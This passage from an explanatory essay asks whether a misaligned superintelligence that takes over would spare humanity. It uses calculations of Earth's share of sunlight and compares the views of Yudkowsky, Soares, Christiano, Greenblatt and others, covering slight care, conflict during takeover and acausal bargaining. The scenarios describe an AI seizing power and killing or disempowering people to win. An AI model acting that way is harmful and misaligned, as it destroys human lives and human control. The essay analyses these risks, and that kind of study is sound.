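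Despite these doubts, he is willing to accept that an AI pursuing slightly wrong long-term goals as hard as it could would leave the world roughly valueless, unless it gave real weight to something exactly right. His preferred solution is to build AIs that follow instructions and refuse to seize power, so that nobody has to trust their judgment about what the universe should be like.

### The price of sunlight

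Staying alive requires much less than a good use of the whole universe. A common argument against extinction is that a superintelligence would have so much else to use that it could easily spare Earth. We can calculate what this would cost for sunlight. By the time the Sun's light reaches Earth, it has spread over a sphere with a radius of about 149.6 million kilometres. Earth blocks a disc with a radius of 6,371 kilometres. Its share of the light is the area of the disc divided by the area of the sphere:

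π × 6,371² / (4π × 149,600,000²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors but left a gap for Earth's sunlight would give up about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's energy. Over a year, that is as much as the Sun produces in about 14 thousandths of a second.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence wouldn't leave Earth its sunlight merely because it is a tiny fraction of the Sun's output. The same fraction of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77.18, and Arnault won't send you that merely because he can afford it. Yudkowsky doesn't expect people to get the sunlight by trade either. To get $77 from Arnault that way, you would need something he wanted and couldn't get more cheaply elsewhere, and a superintelligence could probably make anything people had to offer.

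The comparison is a little unfair to Arnault, who has good reason not to give strangers $77. Giving that much to each of eight billion people would cost more than three times his fortune, whereas an AI would have only one Earth to spare. He also gives far more when he cares about the cause. In 2019, his family and his company pledged €200 million to rebuild Notre-Dame, more than two million times $77. So the example supports Yudkowsky's claim that an AI won't spare people just because doing so would take little of its resources, but it also shows that the amount matters little to someone who cares. One commenter on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, the version of his essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts its conclusion for superintelligences that "don't care about you", so the remaining dispute is whether they would care.

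### Would slight care be enough?

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, argues in a comment on Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI's slight care for humans could be enough for them to survive. He estimates that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. He also thinks a very powerful AI would need few resources to protect itself from people. Even a moderately advanced civilisation, he estimates, could keep the chance of serious trouble from humanity below one in a billion using much less than a trillionth of its resources. With so little at stake for the AI, Christiano argues, even a tiny preference for human survival or for human extinction would decide the matter.

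Many people care slightly about weaker beings. In the same debate, Christiano suggested that people would collectively spend much more than a millionth of their resources on protecting any weaker beings that existed. An AI that spent a millionth of the Sun's output on humanity would give people about 2,200 times the sunlight that now reaches Earth.

A trillionth of the Sun's output would provide about 20 times as much power as humanity uses today, but less than a four-hundredth of the sunlight that reaches Earth. If the AI had only the Sun's energy, people might survive indoors while forests and crops died. If it controlled a thousand similar stars, a trillionth of their combined output would be more than enough to replace Earth's sunlight. Whether an AI that spends a trillionth of its energy on people leaves them a living planet therefore depends on how much energy it controls.

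An AI that wanted to use all the material in the Solar System's planets would give up far more by leaving Earth intact than it would by sparing only Earth's sunlight, since Earth contains about one part in 450 of that material. An AI in a hurry might also have to expand more slowly to keep its industry from ruining the human habitat. Christiano finds it complicated to work out how much the delay would matter to it.

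### Care for the wrong thing

Soares accepts part of this argument. He thinks people living today would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI cared enough to devote a trillionth of its resources to satisfying the preferences of existing weak agents, and did so in precisely the right way. But he objects that this last condition might not be met, because an AI could have a preference that resembled kindness and still not do what people would want.

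An AI that wanted to satisfy the preferences of weak agents would have to decide what counted as an agent, and people might have to share its help with insects. It would also have to decide which preferences to satisfy, and the easiest method might be to change people so that they wanted very little. An AI that valued human beings as interesting objects might record every brain in detail and dismantle the originals, leaving no living people who were free to run their own lives.

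Human affection can also cause harm. Breeders gave pugs flat faces because buyers found the look charming, and many of the dogs now struggle to breathe. But pugs are numerous and well fed, so distorted care may be more likely to keep a species alive than to give it a good life.

On the *If Anyone Builds It* website, Yudkowsky and Soares compare the hope that an AI will learn the right kind of care from human data with the hope that monkeys at typewriters will produce Shakespeare. Asking only for the first act of *Hamlet* and correcting the spelling makes the monkeys vastly more likely to succeed, but they still have almost no chance. The comparison leaves out that training isn't random typing, because it repeatedly adjusts a model towards what its developers reward. A language model can recite long passages of *Hamlet*, which is evidence that training can hit a very narrow target when developers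 can check the result word by word, though they can't check an AI's motives this way.

Christiano's and Soares's positions therefore depend on different judgements about training, and calculating how much an AI would give up by leaving us enough sunlight can't settle which is right. Christiano thinks an AI could easily end up slightly kind, since humans are slightly kind to many animals. Soares thinks most things one might call slight kindness would turn out badly for us.

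### The struggle for control

An AI that could easily spare people once it had won might still kill them in order to win. For example, people might build a rival superintelligence, and Soares thinks destroying humanity would probably be easier for the AI than protecting everything it owned from such a rival. Christiano agrees that killing most people might be the easiest way to win a conflict, especially for a relatively weak AI, but he expects this advantage to be negligible for a very powerful one.

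Sparing people during the struggle could mean an enormous expected loss for an AI. Suppose that leaving people alive raised its chance of defeat from zero to one in a thousand, and that it would lose everything if defeated. Sparing them would then reduce its expected gains by a thousandth, a fraction about two million times as large as the fraction of the Sun's output that reaches Earth.

| What the AI would give up | Share of what it could have | Would it spare people if it would pay up to a millionth? |
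|---|---|---|
| Earth's sunlight | 4.5 in 10 billion | Yes |
| Resources to guard against people after winning | Less than 1 in a trillion | Yes |
| A one in a thousand chance of losing the struggle | 1 in 1,000 | No |
| Earth's material, if the AI can use only the planets | About 1 in 450 | No |

The AI most dangerous to people's lives might be one just strong enough to take over. A much stronger AI could disarm people without hurting them, and they would pose little threat to it afterwards. But that wouldn't help people if the weaker AI came first. Also, an AI that cared only slightly about people would not accept a one in a thousand risk of defeat to spare them, though one that cared a great deal might.

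Taking these dangers into account, Christiano thinks an AI takeover is reasonably likely to kill billions of people, with "more like a 50% than a 99% chance". Less than half of that probability comes from AIs that are completely indifferent to people and kill them incidentally. The rest includes AIs that care a bit about people but fail to coordinate with one another, AIs that kill people in a conflict, and AIs with a preference that human survival frustrates, such as spite. He criticises Soares for explaining badly why the probability isn't closer to 1%, but he isn't claiming that people would probably be fine.

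Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, and Christiano later discussed whether an AI with no affection for humans might keep people alive as part of a bargain. Suppose people had a 1% chance of building a superintelligence with human values, and failed. The AI that took over might reason that a human-friendly AI could have been in its place. Both AIs would benefit from a policy that whichever one takes over uses some of its resources for what the other wants. If people's share matched their 1% chance, it would be about 22 million times the fraction of the Sun's output that reaches Earth.

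The two AIs could never meet, because at most one of them would exist. Each would have to act on the expectation that the other would reason the same way, and philosophers disagree about whether it is rational to cooperate on that basis. Soares has argued that decision theory doesn't guarantee people a good outcome. Others suggest that an AI might spare humanity to show possible aliens, or later versions of itself, that it was trustworthy. That might give it a reason to keep people alive, but not to let them govern themselves.

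### Extinction, survival or a good future

These positions predict different outcomes partly because they rest on different assumptions about the AI. The first three rows below cover cases where a misaligned superintelligence has taken over, and the last two cover what might happen if training went better.

| Position | People alive at the time | The rest of the future |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Extinction | Almost nothing of value to humans |
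| Christiano | About an even chance that billions die; otherwise, many may survive without control | Largely decided by the AI |
| The bargaining argument that Greenblatt discusses | Survival is more likely, but people probably lack control | Mostly decided by the AI, with some share for human values |
| Grace, if the AI's values are close enough | Survival | Perhaps about as good as if other humans had decided it |
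| Carlsmith, if AIs follow instructions and refuse to seize power | Survival, with people still in control | Good if people use that control well |

Someone could agree with Yudkowsky about the value of the universe and with Christiano about the survival of people on Earth. For example, an AI might give people a sunny planet and perfect medicine but forbid them to leave, and fill every other solar system with something no human would want. Eight billion people could live well this way for millions of years, if the AI kept caring about them and was right about what they needed.
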